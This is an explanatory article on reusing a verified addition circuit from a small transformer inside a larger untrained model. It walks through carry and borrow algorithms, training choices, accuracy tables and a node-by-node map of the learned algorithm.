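# Inserting a verified addition circuit into an untrained transformer so that it adds and subtracts

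## What was inserted, and into what

In a 2024 experiment in reusing parts of neural networks, described in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2025), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add five-digit numbers. They worked out from its internals which algorithm it uses. They then copied its weights, the numbers set by training, into a larger, untrained transformer, and trained that model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition questions. They found that the larger model answered both kinds of question accurately and used the copied parts for both.

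A circuit here is the part of a network's weights that together carries out one identifiable computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses a stricter definition that requires the values inside a circuit to be enough to reproduce a behaviour when an experimenter intervenes on them, which makes claims about circuits testable. The first model learned its addition circuit from examples. The researchers then verified it, meaning that experiments on the model's internals and many test questions supported their account of it, but they gave no formal proof. The copied weights did not give the larger model the ability to subtract; the paper reports no subtraction by that model before its further training.

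In a second line of work, researchers calculate the weights and write them in, without training. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public ranking of very small transformers that add ten-digit numbers, separates trained entries, whose weights were learned from data, from hand-coded entries, whose weights were set analytically. A hand-coded entry proves that a transformer of that shape can represent addition, whether or not training would ever have found those weights. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) writes exact arithmetic circuits into full-sized language models that IBM and Alibaba had already trained, setting the weights by hand and using no training examples. Hand-set weights show what the architecture allows, whereas copying a learned circuit tests whether a part that emerged in one network still works inside another, and whether people who understood it in the first can still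 recognise it in the second.

### How a question looks to the model

A transformer reads and writes text in units called tokens. In a large language model, a token is often a word or a piece of a word, and models differ in how they split numbers. According to Sah, IBM's Granite 4.2 uses chunks of one to three digits, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 takes one digit at a time. Quirke and colleagues give every digit its own token, so the hundreds digit of a five-digit number is always in the same place. They cite Liu and Low, who attribute the arithmetic ability of Meta's LLaMA models mainly to splitting numbers consistently.

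The addition model's vocabulary consists of the ten digits and the symbols +, −, =, * and /, though the experiments include no multiplication or division. A question with two five-digit numbers takes twelve tokens, and its answer takes six. For 12345+67890= the correct answer is 080235, with a leading zero because the sum of two five-digit numbers may need a sixth digit.

| Part | Tokens | Names |
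|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 2 3 4 5 | D4 D3 D2 D1 D0 |
| Operation | + | |
| Second number | 6 7 8 9 0 | D′4 D′3 D′2 D′1 D′0 |
| Equals sign | = | |
| Answer | 0 8 0 2 3 5 | A5 A4 A3 A2 A1 A0 |

Digits are numbered from the right, so D0, D′0 and A0 are the units digits and each index gives the digit's power of ten. The mixed models, which both add and subtract, also put a sign in front of the answer, because it can be negative, as in 10000−90000 = −80000.

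The model writes its answer from the highest digit down, the opposite of the order taught at school. In the example A4 is 8, although the digits above it, 1 and 6, add up to only 7. The extra 1 is a carry that starts in the hundreds column, where 3+8 makes 11, and passes through the thousands column, where it raises 2+7 from 9 to 10. To get A4 right, the model has to account for both columns before it has written either of their digits.

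### What happens inside

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called the embedding matrix. The table has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's embedding. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of another small transformer that does arithmetic, starts with the same lookup. Lookup alone would give all five digits of 44444 the same vector, and nothing would distinguish the units from the ten-thousands, so many transformers add a second vector for the position. In the notation of *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), the token at position i enters the network as x_i + z(i), where x_i is its embedding and z(i) depends only on its position.

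From there on, every position carries one running vector, known as the residual stream. In the 28-layer language model that *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes, this vector has 1,536 entries. Each part of a layer computes f(h) from the current vector h and adds the result back, so that h becomes h + f(h). Because the layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, a component in the second layer can use what a component in the first layer added. An experimenter can also remove one component's contribution, leave the others in place, and see which answers go wrong.

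Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At the current position t it computes a vector called a query, q_t. For t and each position before it, it computes a key, k_s, and a value, v_s. It then compares the query with each key and hands out shares of attention:

share of position s = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_u exp(q_t · k_u / √d)

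Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the positions the head can attend to, so the shares add up to 1. The head averages the values, weighted by these shares, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at position t. In the five-digit addition model, one first-layer head at the position of D′2 attends to D2, so both hundreds digits of the question, 3 and 8 in the example, are then available at the position of D′2.

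The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then does most of the computation on them, handling each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function lets the layer handle thresholds. For example, two digits produce a carry by themselves when they sum to 10 but not when they sum to 9, and no fixed weighted sum of the two digits jumps like that.

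After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at a position into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. A transformer of this type outputs nothing else, so to answer a whole question it predicts one token, appends it to the text, and runs again. At the equals sign of 12345+67890= the addition model should give 0 the highest probability. With that 0 appended, it should predict 8, and so on for six predictions. Heads cannot read from later positions, so only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out for a much larger model. Earlier positions in the addition model can prepare partial results, such as the sum of the two hundreds digits, but the equals sign is the first position with access to the whole question, and the model must already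 predict the highest digit there.

The weights are the entries of all these matrices, and before training they are random numbers. An untrained transformer has the same kinds of parts as a trained one, including heads, MLP layers and a residual stream. It also assigns a probability to every token, but these probabilities have nothing to do with arithmetic. Training uses questions with their answers to adjust the weights a little at a time so that the right tokens become more probable.

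Inserting the addition circuit meant overwriting some of the larger model's random weights with learned ones. The addition model has two layers, each with three attention heads and one MLP layer. The larger model in the 2024 experiment had three layers with four heads each, and the learned weights were copied into the first three heads and the MLP layer of each of its first two layers. Six of its twelve heads and two of its three MLP layers therefore started with copied weights, while the other heads and the third MLP layer started with random ones.

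The researchers describe the algorithm in terms of nodes. A node is one head or one MLP layer at one token position, and many of the possible nodes play no part in any answer. But a head uses the same weights at every position, so nobody can copy its work at D′2 without also copying its work at the equals sign. The researchers therefore inserted all the addition model's heads and MLP layers into the larger model, including the idle nodes.

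An untrained model also makes insertion easier, because it has no existing abilities to damage and training can still fit the rest of the model around the circuit. Sah's language models, by contrast, had to keep handling ordinary text after the arithmetic was inserted.

### Why reuse a verified part

The paper first appeared in 2024 under a title that states its motive, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. Understanding what a network does takes a lot of work, even when the network only adds. If researchers could do that work once for a small component and then build the component into larger models, they would have less of each larger model to check. Quirke and colleagues called a component that had passed their checks "known-good". They reported that understanding the addition model helped them understand the mixed one, because the mixed model used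 largely the same nodes for addition.

They hoped to go well beyond subtraction. A compact known-good model might be inserted into an existing large language model, perhaps in place of the nodes that other researchers had linked to its arithmetic mistakes. Small teams could each build one component to an agreed quality standard, for use in many models. The researchers thought logical operators such as AND and OR were a worthwhile next target, and also mentioned frameworks for ethical decision-making. The experiment itself covered only arithmetic in an untrained model.

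The case for reuse has a weakness. Training on subtraction can change every copied weight, so the checks done on the addition model may not hold for the mixed model, which has to be checked again. How much labour the reuse saves depends on how much easier this second check is than analysing an unfamiliar network, and the 2024 paper does not measure that. It reports that the experiments done on the addition model had not been finished on the mixed model and that the mixed model's algorithm had not been written down, and it does not claim that the model is known-good. It also reports that small changes in the training set-up often moved a calculation to different nodes, after which the tests had to be adjusted by hand.

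By February 2025 the paper had a new title, *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, and a new emphasis. The new abstract does not mention trust or verified components. It describes a study of 44 models that add, subtract or do both, on questions of 5 to 15 digits, and its main claim is that the addition models all learn the same algorithm. Arithmetic is now a test case for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned from its weights and internal activity. The insertion is now a "parameter transfer" experiment on fourteen of the models, some of them no larger than the addition models whose weights they received. The experiment tests how learning a second operation changes the parts a network had developed for the first, and whether starting with an addition model's weights makes a model better at subtraction.

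## The arithmetic the circuit must carry out

How much an addition model's weights can help with subtraction depends partly on how much the two operations have in common. To compare them, Quirke and colleagues split each operation into small sub-tasks, most of which deal with a single pair of digits. They later use the sub-tasks' names to label what particular nodes compute, but the definitions are ordinary arithmetic and don't depend on a network.

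### Why the first answer digit is the hardest

For the school method, which starts at the units, write r_n for the carry that enters column n. No carry enters the units, so r_0 = 0, and every column follows the same two rules:

A_n = (D_n + D′_n + r_n) mod 10

r_{n+1} = 1 if D_n + D′_n + r_n ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, so 13 mod 10 is 3. The carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible sum at any step is 9+9+1 = 19. Each step uses only two digits and the carry from the previous step.

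A model that writes the highest digit first has to determine where this chain of carries ends before it writes anything. For example, 44444+55555 is 099999, and 44444+55556 is 100000. The questions differ only in their last digit, but all six digits of the answer differ. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that a network has to learn a function of only three inputs if it writes the units first, but a function of every digit in both numbers if it writes the highest digit first. Small models trained on reversed answers did much better.

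Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, isolated the effect of digit order by testing the same trained weights with two different orders. They trained a two-layer masked diffusion model, which starts from a blank answer and can fill in the digits in any order, to add 32-digit numbers. When it filled in the digits from the units upwards, it got every test sum right. When it started with whichever digit it was most confident about, it failed on 0.8% of the sums in which a digit depended on a carry from at least 28 columns away. In the failures that Kim and No examined, the wrong digit was off by one and stood just above the long carry chain.

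A carry that passes through several columns is called a cascade. Long cascades are rare, which makes the problem easy to miss. The carry out of a column depends on the carry into it only when the column's two digits sum to exactly 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs. With random digits, the chance that w columns in a row all sum to 9 is therefore 10^−w. In five-digit addition, the first digit of the answer depends on the units pair only if the four pairs above it all sum to 9, which happens once in 10,000 questions. For a carry to run the whole way, as in 55555+44445 = 100000, the units pair must also sum to at least 10, as 45 of the 100 pairs do. This happens in 0.0045% of random questions, though Quirke and colleagues give 0.002%.

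A method that looks only one column to the right will therefore be right most of the time. It can't determine the first digit of 147+255 = 402, because the tens digits sum to 9 and the first digit could be 3 or 4. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that two language models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, behaved much like this. The models wrote the first digit of three-digit sums correctly in roughly 95% to 98% of cases. The researchers predicted 97.4% for a one-column method that guesses when it is unsure, but they counted the 19 possible digit sums, 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the prediction would be 95%. Better evidence comes from tests they built around particular carries, in which the models struggled just where the tens digits summed to 9.

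### Adding with a three-way carry

The two simplest sub-tasks ignore all other columns. SA (simple addition) is the digit that a pair gives on its own, and SC (simple carry) records whether the pair produces a carry on its own:

SA_n = (D_n + D′_n) mod 10

SC_n = 1 if D_n + D′_n ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model computed each answer digit by adding only its SA and the SC of the column to its right. On 555+448, it would get the units and tens digits right. In the units, 5+8 is 13, so the digit is 3 and SC is 1. In the tens, 5+4+1 is 10, so the digit is 0. But the tens pair sums to only 9 without the carry, so its SC is 0 and the hundreds digit would be 9. The hundreds pair also has an SC of 0, so the thousands digit would be 0. The result would be 0903 instead of 1003.

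Looking one column further down does not fix this. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer model and summarised its method in pseudocode. The pseudocode has a further test, Make Sum 9, which checks whether a pair of digits sums to exactly 9, so that a carry from two columns down can pass through the column in between. On 555+448 it corrects the hundreds digit but still gives 0003, because the thousands digit needs a carry from three columns down. The model itself had the same weakness. It could compute 45+55 = 100 but could not reliably compute 445+555 = 1000.

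What SC leaves out is the difference between a pair that cannot produce a carry and a pair that will produce one if it receives one. The sub-task ST keeps them apart by giving each pair one of three states. For every pair above the units:

ST_n = 0 if D_n + D′_n ≤ 8

ST_n = 1 if D_n + D′_n ≥ 10

ST_n = U, for uncertain, if D_n + D′_n = 9

Nothing can carry into the units pair, so a sum of 9 there stays 9 and the pair has only two states. ST_0 is 1 if the units digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

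A rule called TriAdd then settles the uncertain cases. It takes the state of a column and the state of whatever lies below, and returns the lower state only if the upper one is uncertain:

TriAdd(x, y) = x if x is 0 or 1, and y if x is U

Applied from the units upwards, TriAdd gives SV, the carry that really leaves each column once all the lower digits count:

SV_0 = ST_0, and SV_n = TriAdd(ST_n, SV_{n−1})

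Every SV is 0 or 1, because the units state is, and TriAdd never returns U when its second input is 0 or 1. The answer follows directly. The units digit is SA_0, every other digit is (SA_n + SV_{n−1}) mod 10, and the extra digit at the front is the SV of the highest pair. For 555+448 the values are:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 8 |
| SA | 9 | 9 | 3 |
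| SC | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ST | U | U | 1 |
| SV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The model has to write the thousands digit first. This digit is SV_2, or TriAdd(U, TriAdd(U, 1)). The inner TriAdd gives 1, so the outer one also gives 1. In the hundreds place, 9+1 is 10, so the model writes 0. The tens place is also 9+1, so the model writes 0 again. The units digit is 3, and the answer is 1003.

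SV is always the true carry, which is easy to prove. A pair that sums to 10 or more always carries. A pair that sums to 8 or less never carries, because an incoming carry brings it to at most 9. A pair that sums to 9 carries only if it receives a carry. Since SV is right at the units, it is right at the tens, and so on up to the highest digit. This proves that the method adds numbers of any length correctly, but not that any given network follows it. SC is redundant once ST and SV are available, although Quirke and colleagues found that some of their models compute it anyway.

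Hardware designers describe the three states by saying that a column kills, generates or propagates a carry. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder*, a paper on arithmetic circuits for quantum computers, applies the same labels to runs of columns. A run propagates only if every column in it does. Otherwise, it takes the state of its highest column that kills or generates. A run that reaches down to the units never propagates, for the reason given above. Two neighbouring runs combine just as two columns do, so an adder can join columns into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, covering 32 columns in five rounds. This shortcut matters in a two-layer transformer, which has no room for a separate step per digit. It also lets work start on the highest digits before the units digit of the second number has appeared in the text.

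That freedom depends on keeping U as a possible result. The TriAdd formula that Quirke and colleagues printed in 2024 gives 0 for two uncertain states. This is harmless when the calculation starts from the units, because the lower input is then never uncertain. If the calculation started from the top of 555+448, the formula would combine the uncertain hundreds and tens pairs into a 0 and lose the carry from the units.

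### Subtracting with borrows

Subtraction has borrows where addition has carries. When the digit in the first number is too small, its column takes ten from the column to the left, which loses 1. As long as the first number is at least as large as the second, three sub-tasks are enough. MD is the difference of one pair of digits, and MB is the pair's borrow state:

MD_n = (D_n − D′_n) mod 10

MB_n = 1 if D_n < D′_n

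MB_n = 0 if D_n > D′_n

MB_n = U if D_n = D′_n

For a negative difference, mod 10 means adding ten, so (5 − 9) mod 10 is 6, the same digit as 15 − 9. A pair of equal digits is uncertain because its difference is 0, as in 2 − 2, so its column must borrow if the column to its right does. The units column has no column to its right, so equal digits there mean no borrow and MB_0 is 0. The 2024 version of the paper calls the three-way state MT and uses MB for the test of whether D_n is smaller than D′_n.

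The third sub-task, MV, is the borrow after all the lower digits count, and TriAdd produces it exactly as it produces SV:

MV_0 = MB_0, and MV_n = TriAdd(MB_n, MV_{n−1})

The units digit of the answer is MD_0, and every other digit is (MD_n − MV_{n−1}) mod 10. For 325−129:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 5 and 9 |
| MD | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| MB | 0 | U | 1 |
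| MV | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The units column borrows from the tens. The tens digits are equal, so the tens column must borrow from the hundreds, and its result digit is (0 − 1) mod 10 = 9. After lending 1, the hundreds column has 2 − 1 = 1 left. It does not need to borrow, so the answer is positive, +196.

If the second number is 329 instead of 129, the hundreds column needs to borrow. Its digits are now 3 and 3, so MB_2 is uncertain, the borrow from the units passes through both higher columns, and MV_2 is 1. There is no thousands column to borrow from. The top column needs to borrow exactly when the first number is smaller than the second, so this borrow determines the sign of the answer. A model that kept using MD would write 996, which is 1000−4, instead of the correct answer, −004.

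To get the digits of a negative answer, the model has to subtract the first number from the second. ND is the digit difference with the operands swapped:

ND_n = (D′_n − D_n) mod 10

For 325−329 the ND digits are 0, 0 and 4. The borrows, which Quirke and colleagues call NV, also have to come from the swapped subtraction, 329−325. No column needs a borrow there, so the ND digits don't change and the answer is −004. For 129−325 the ND digits are 2, 0 and 6. The swapped subtraction, 325−129, needs a borrow in the units column that carries through the tens to the hundreds, so the answer is −196. An appendix to the 2024 paper prints the MD formula for ND as well, but with that formula the answer to 325−329 would end in 6.

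NV and MV have opposite values only when the lower digits of the two numbers differ somewhere. In 325−425, both numbers end in 25, so no borrow reaches the hundreds whichever number is subtracted from the other, and MV_1 and NV_1 are both 0.

In subtraction, the sign poses the same difficulty as the first digit does in addition, because the mixed models write it before any digit and it may depend on the units. The leftmost pair of digits that differ determines the sign, and a yes-or-no comparison of each pair is not enough to identify that pair. The 2024 paper sketches such a comparison, GT, which records whether D_n is at least as large as D′_n. Taken literally, the printed rule for combining the GT values fails on 129−325. Although 1 is less than 3 in the hundreds, the rule continues to the tens and uses them to classify 129 as the larger number.

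A model can also get the digits of an answer right but the sign wrong. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested eight language models before and after training them to follow instructions. Before this training, OLMo-2-13B answered only 3.7% of the questions with negative answers correctly, but 95.6% if missing minus signs were ignored. Several other models often got the digits wrong too, unless the prompt included a few solved examples. In all three models tested with simple classifiers, the classifiers could still read the correct sign from the internal activity at least 99% of the time, so the information was present but the models failed to write it. After instruction training, the eight models scored between 88% and 100%.

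### Subtraction as addition

TriAdd resolves carries and borrows alike, which suggests that a network could use one set of parts for both. Mechanical calculators long used the method of complements to subtract with parts built for addition. Quirke and colleagues do not describe their models as working this way, but the method shows how closely related addition and subtraction are.

Replace every digit of the second number by 9 minus that digit. For three-digit numbers this is the same as subtracting the number from 999, and it never needs a borrow because no digit exceeds 9. Then add the result to the first number, and add 1:

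D + (999 − D′) + 1 = (D − D′) + 1000

For 325−129, the number 129 becomes 870, and 325+870+1 is 1196. Dropping the leading 1 takes away the surplus thousand and leaves 196.

The match holds column by column. The complemented pair sums to D_n + 9 − D′_n, which is below, at or above 9 according to how the two original digits compare:

| | D_n < D′_n | D_n = D′_n | D_n > D′_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_n + (9 − D′_n) | 8 or less | 9 | 10 or more |
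| Carry state of (D_n, 9 − D′_n) | 0 | U | 1 |
| Borrow state of (D_n, D′_n) | 1 | U | 0 |

So the borrow state of a pair is the carry state of its complemented pair, with 0 and 1 exchanged and U unchanged. In 325−129, the complemented pairs are 3 and 8, 2 and 7, and 5 and 0. Their carry states are 1, U and 0, and the borrow states of the original pairs are 0, U and 1. The answer digits also agree, because SA of the complemented pair is one less than MD (modulo 10). If a carry arrives, no borrow was due and the digit is MD; otherwise a borrow was due and the digit is MD − 1.

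Only the units column needs different treatment, because the extra 1 is added there. If a complemented units pair sums to 9, the extra 1 raises it to 10 and produces a carry, whereas a sum of 9 in plain addition produces none. Equal units digits need this carry. For example, 325−325 becomes 325+674+1 = 1000, which has a leading 1, and the answer is +000.

If no carry leaves the top column, the first number was smaller and the answer is negative. For 325−329, the sum is 325+670+1 = 996, with no leading 1. This total is 1000 minus the size of the answer, so finding the size requires a second complement. That gives 999−996+1 = 4, and the answer is −004. A shorter method leaves out both extra 1s, so that 325+670 = 995 and 999−995 = 4.

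An addition circuit could therefore perform most of the steps of subtraction, but it lacks several things that the method needs. It didn't need to read the operator during training, because every question had a plus sign in the same place. A mixed model must read that token before it can interpret any pair of digits.

It also cannot complement a digit, which means exchanging 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on, in the second number only and only after a minus sign. A network can get the same result without complements. SA and MD are both tables that assign one of ten digits to each of the 100 possible pairs, and training can add the MD table alongside the SA table. The complement argument shows that reuse is possible in principle, but not whether training finds it.

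The extra 1 at the units changes the rule for the column on which every cascade depends. Without it, every positive answer would be too small by one, and subtracting two equal numbers would look like a negative case. For example, 325−325 would become 325+674, which is 999 and produces no carry.

The sign takes the least new computation and has the widest effect. An addition circuit already needs the carry out of the top column for the first digit of a sum, and in subtraction that carry determines the sign. The model has to write it as a plus or minus instead of a 1 or 0, and if it is a minus, every digit that follows has to come from subtracting the numbers in reverse order. Once the sign is written, the model can attend to it when predicting later digits instead of comparing the two numbers again. Quirke and colleagues label attention to the operator OPR and attention to the sign SGN.

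## Training an addition model worth copying

Copying a circuit also copies its mistakes, so Quirke and colleagues wanted an addition model that hardly ever failed. Their target was "six nines", or 99.9999% accuracy, which allows one wrong answer per million questions. The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez described in 2023 reached only about 99% accuracy on five-digit sums. In later tests, a one-layer model of the same shape got 12,621 questions per million wrong.

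### Where the one-layer model fails

The one-layer model does all its useful computation at six positions, from the equals sign to A1, and produces one answer digit at each. At every position, its three heads attend to three neighbouring digit pairs, moving from left to right as the model produces the answer. For the thousands digit, one head supplies the thousands pair's SA, which has ten possible values. Another shows whether the hundreds pair carries, sums to 9 or does neither, and the third shows whether the tens pair carries. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this.

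The researchers tested each of the three heads by replacing its output with its average output and measuring the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p. On questions without carries, the average loss before any replacement was 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. Replacing the SA head's output raised the loss to 3.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.5%. Replacing the output of either other head raised it only to 0.08.

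The head that attends to the hundreds pair distinguishes the three states of ST. But the model cannot chain these states, so it goes wrong when a pair sums to 10 or more and the next two pairs to its left each sum to 9. With random digits, the chance of that pattern at a given place is 45% × 10% × 10%, or 0.45%. In a five-digit sum the pattern can start in the units, tens or hundreds column, and no two of these can occur together. A method that computes each carry from only the two columns to the right should therefore fail on 1.35% of random questions, or 13,500 per million. The measured 12,621 is close enough to suggest that this limitation causes nearly all the failures.

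The average loss barely showed the model's weakness on long carry cascades. Quirke and Barez measured the highest loss, 0.046, on the tens digit, which depends on a single carry, and a loss below 0.001 on the first two digits, where long cascades end. They found the weakness by working out the model's algorithm, predicting which sums it would get wrong, and testing those sums.

### What a second layer adds

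An attention head reads the residual stream at other positions as it was at the start of the head's layer. At the start of the first layer, the stream holds only each token and its position. A one-layer model could therefore compute at D′1 whether the tens pair carries, but no later position could read the result. Quirke and Barez considered early calculation feasible and suggested that training might favour a compact algorithm that leaves all calculation until the equals sign. The one-layer architecture is enough to explain why the calculation happens there. Heads in a second layer can read what the first layer computed at earlier positions, so a two-layer model can compute carry states while it is still reading the second number and combine them at the equals sign.

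*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a similar division of labour in models of a different design. Most of them processed the whole question at once and produced all three digits of the answer together, so the order of the digits didn't matter. Kruthoff trained them on three-digit addition problems with answers below 1,000. The one-layer models never became fully accurate, while all six two-layer models did.

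In the two-layer models, the first layer mostly adds the two digits of each pair. Like ST, its output distinguishes sums of 10 or more, sums of 9, and smaller sums. In the second layer, one head determines which digits need a carry, and the MLP layer adds it. When Kruthoff removed the MLP layer, the digits that needed a carry were right at most 14% of the time, and the wrong ones were exactly 1 too low. Without the head, the model still added every carry that was due, but it also added a carry to roughly half of the digits that needed none. Kruthoff found the same arrangement in small models that write one token at a time, and suggestive signs of it in three language models of seven billion parameters.

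### The training recipe

Quirke and colleagues gave their model two layers with three heads each. They count 14 tokens in its vocabulary, although they list 15 digits and symbols. Each training step uses a batch of 64 questions and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the answer digits. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, is 0.00008, and the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, is 0.1. A run takes up to an hour on a single T4, a modest data-centre graphics processor.

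Every step uses newly generated questions, so the model cannot succeed by memorising answers. A run of 30,000 steps covers 1.92 million questions, about 0.02% of the 10 billion possible questions. If they were all random, only about 86 would have a carry that runs from the units to the front of the answer, or about one every 350 batches.

The researchers therefore enriched the training data with rare cases, such as sums in which several digit pairs in a row add up to 9. In 54321+45679, the units pair, 1+9, starts a carry that passes through the four higher pairs (2+7, 3+6, 4+5 and 5+4), and the answer is 100000. In other cases the carry starts further left, as in 44450+55550, where it starts in the tens column and passes through three pairs.

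Several changes to the model or its training did not lower the loss:

- Raising the number of heads from three to four or five, with only one layer, gave no improvement.
- Two layers with two heads each were not enough.
- More cascades in the training data made training faster but did not reduce the loss.
- Spelling out "equals" in place of the equals sign gave the model more positions at which to compute before the first answer digit, and this did not help either. In a one-layer model it could not have helped, because no position can read what another has computed.

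A model with two layers and three heads was the smallest that reduced the loss significantly. In a different appendix, Quirke and colleagues also write that enrichment lowered the loss. Both statements could be true if extra cascades help only a model with enough layers to handle them, but the paper reports no comparison to test this.

### Accuracy by number length

Quirke and colleagues trained fifteen two-layer addition models, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The table shows the longest training run for each digit count, with the one-layer model for comparison.

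| Digits | Training steps | Final loss | Failures per million | Nodes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one layer) | 30,000 | 9.4 × 10⁻² | 12,621 | 21 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 37 |
| 6 | 40,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 46 |
| 7 | 45,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 51 |
| 8 | 45,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 57 |
| 9 | 45,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 81 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 72 |
| 11 | 50,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 | 85 |
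| 12 | 50,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 | 83 |
| 13 | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 97 |
| 14 | 60,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 199 | 103 |
| 15 | 80,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 151 |

No two-layer model for up to 13 digits failed more than three times per million. Strictly, the 11- and 12-digit models miss the six-nines standard, as does a six-digit model that was trained for only 15,000 steps and failed twice. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

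The 14-digit model failed about twenty times as often as the 15-digit one, which had 20,000 more training steps and a different random seed. The table has only one run at each length above six digits, which is too few to tell whether 14 digits is hard for this architecture or whether one run went badly.

A count of zero also means less for longer numbers. About 45 in a million random five-digit questions have a carry that runs through every digit. For ten-digit numbers, fewer than one in two billion do, so random testing would almost certainly miss them.

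Longer training may also make a model simpler. Of two five-digit models started from the same random seed, the one trained for 15,000 steps used 46 nodes and the one trained for 40,000 steps used 37. Neither had any failures.

### From carry states to answer digits

Quirke and colleagues mapped the algorithm of one five-digit model node by node. This model uses 36 nodes at nine positions, from D′2 to A1. It uses nothing computed before D′2, although the two highest digit pairs are complete by then.

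The table traces 12345+67890 = 080235 through the map. Heads are numbered from 0, so H1 is the middle of the three. Each head works with an MLP layer at the same position. The last column lists the answer digits the computation affects.

| Position | Heads | Computation | Value here | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D′2 | H1 | ST_2 | 3+8 = 11, so 1 | A5, A4 |
| D′1 | H1 | ST_1 | 4+9 = 13, so 1 | A5, A4, A3 |
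| D′0 | H1 | SV_1, from ST_1 and the units pair | 1 | A5, A4, A3, A2 |
| = | H1 | SV_3, from the thousands pair and the states above | 2+7 = 9, so U, resolved to 1 | A5 |
| = | H2 | ST_4 | 1+6 = 7, so 0 | A5 |
| A5 | H0, H2 | SA_4 | 7 | A4 |
| A4 | H0, H2 | SA_3 | 9 | A3 |
| A3 | H0, H2 | SA_2 | 1 | A2 |
| A3 | H1 | Carry from the tens pair | 1 | A2 |
| A2 | H0, H2 | SA_1 | 3 | A1 |
| A2 | H1 | SC_0 | 0 | A1 |
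| A1 | H0, H2 | SA_0 | 5 | A0 |

By the time it reaches the equals sign, the model has the state of every digit pair. The ten-thousands pair sums to 7 and cannot carry, so the first digit is 0 regardless of the lower digits. The next digit depends on whether a carry reaches the ten-thousands pair. SA_4 is 7, and the carry that started in the hundreds has passed through the thousands, so the model writes 8. It then writes (9+1) mod 10 = 0, 1+1 = 2, 3 and 5.

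All the heads on the map are in the first layer, so they can read only the original tokens. A head at the equals sign can read the digits 2 and 7, but not what the model computed at D′2. The steps that combine carry states from different positions must therefore involve attention in the second layer, even though the map lists them beside first-layer heads. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers perform TriAdd by storing the output for each combination of inputs.

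The last column of the table shows that a carry state computed early affects answer digits two or more places to its left, but not the digit immediately to its left. For instance, the hundreds state from D′2 affects A4 and A5 but not A3. The model seems to obtain the carry for the neighbouring digit by attending to the raw digits again. The map shows H1 doing this for A2 and A1, where it returns to the tens and units pairs. The map has no entry for H1 at the positions of A5 and A4, but the head's output there also falls into three groups, as it would if it supplied the carries for A4 and A3.

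This duplication is inefficient, and the order of learning may explain it. For A2, the model takes the carry directly from the tens digits and uses the more accurate SV_1 from D′0 only when the two differ. They can differ only when the tens digits sum to 9, so the tens digits alone are enough for 90 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Quirke and colleagues think the model learned to take the carry from the tens digits early in training and learned the correction later. Quirke and Barez's training curves for the one-layer model support an order of this kind, since the loss on questions without carries fell before the loss on questions with them.

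Other models run the same algorithm at different positions or with different numbers of heads. One six-digit model begins its answers with a plus sign, which gives it one more position before the first digit. It computes the states of the two highest digit pairs at that position, after the equals sign, and the tens and hundreds states earlier, at D′1. Some models use two heads for each SA and others use one. Anyone copying a model therefore needs a map of that particular model.

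### Two accounts that did not fit

Quirke and colleagues reached this map after giving up two earlier accounts of the algorithm. They first supposed that the two-layer model kept the yes-or-no tests of the one-layer model and applied them to more columns. With SS for the test of whether a pair sums to exactly 9, the first answer digit would be:

A5 = SC_4 or (SS_4 and SC_3) or (SS_4 and SS_3 and SC_2) or (SS_4 and SS_3 and SS_2 and SC_1) or (SS_4 and SS_3 and SS_2 and SS_1 and SC_0)

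The formula is correct arithmetic, but it uses nine separate yes-or-no values, five for SC and four for SS. The researchers' intuition was that the model had too few useful nodes between D′2 and the equals sign to compute A5 this way, but that is not decisive evidence against the formula. The formula is also closer to the final account than it looks, because SC and SS for the same pair can never both be true, and ST stores them as one three-way value.

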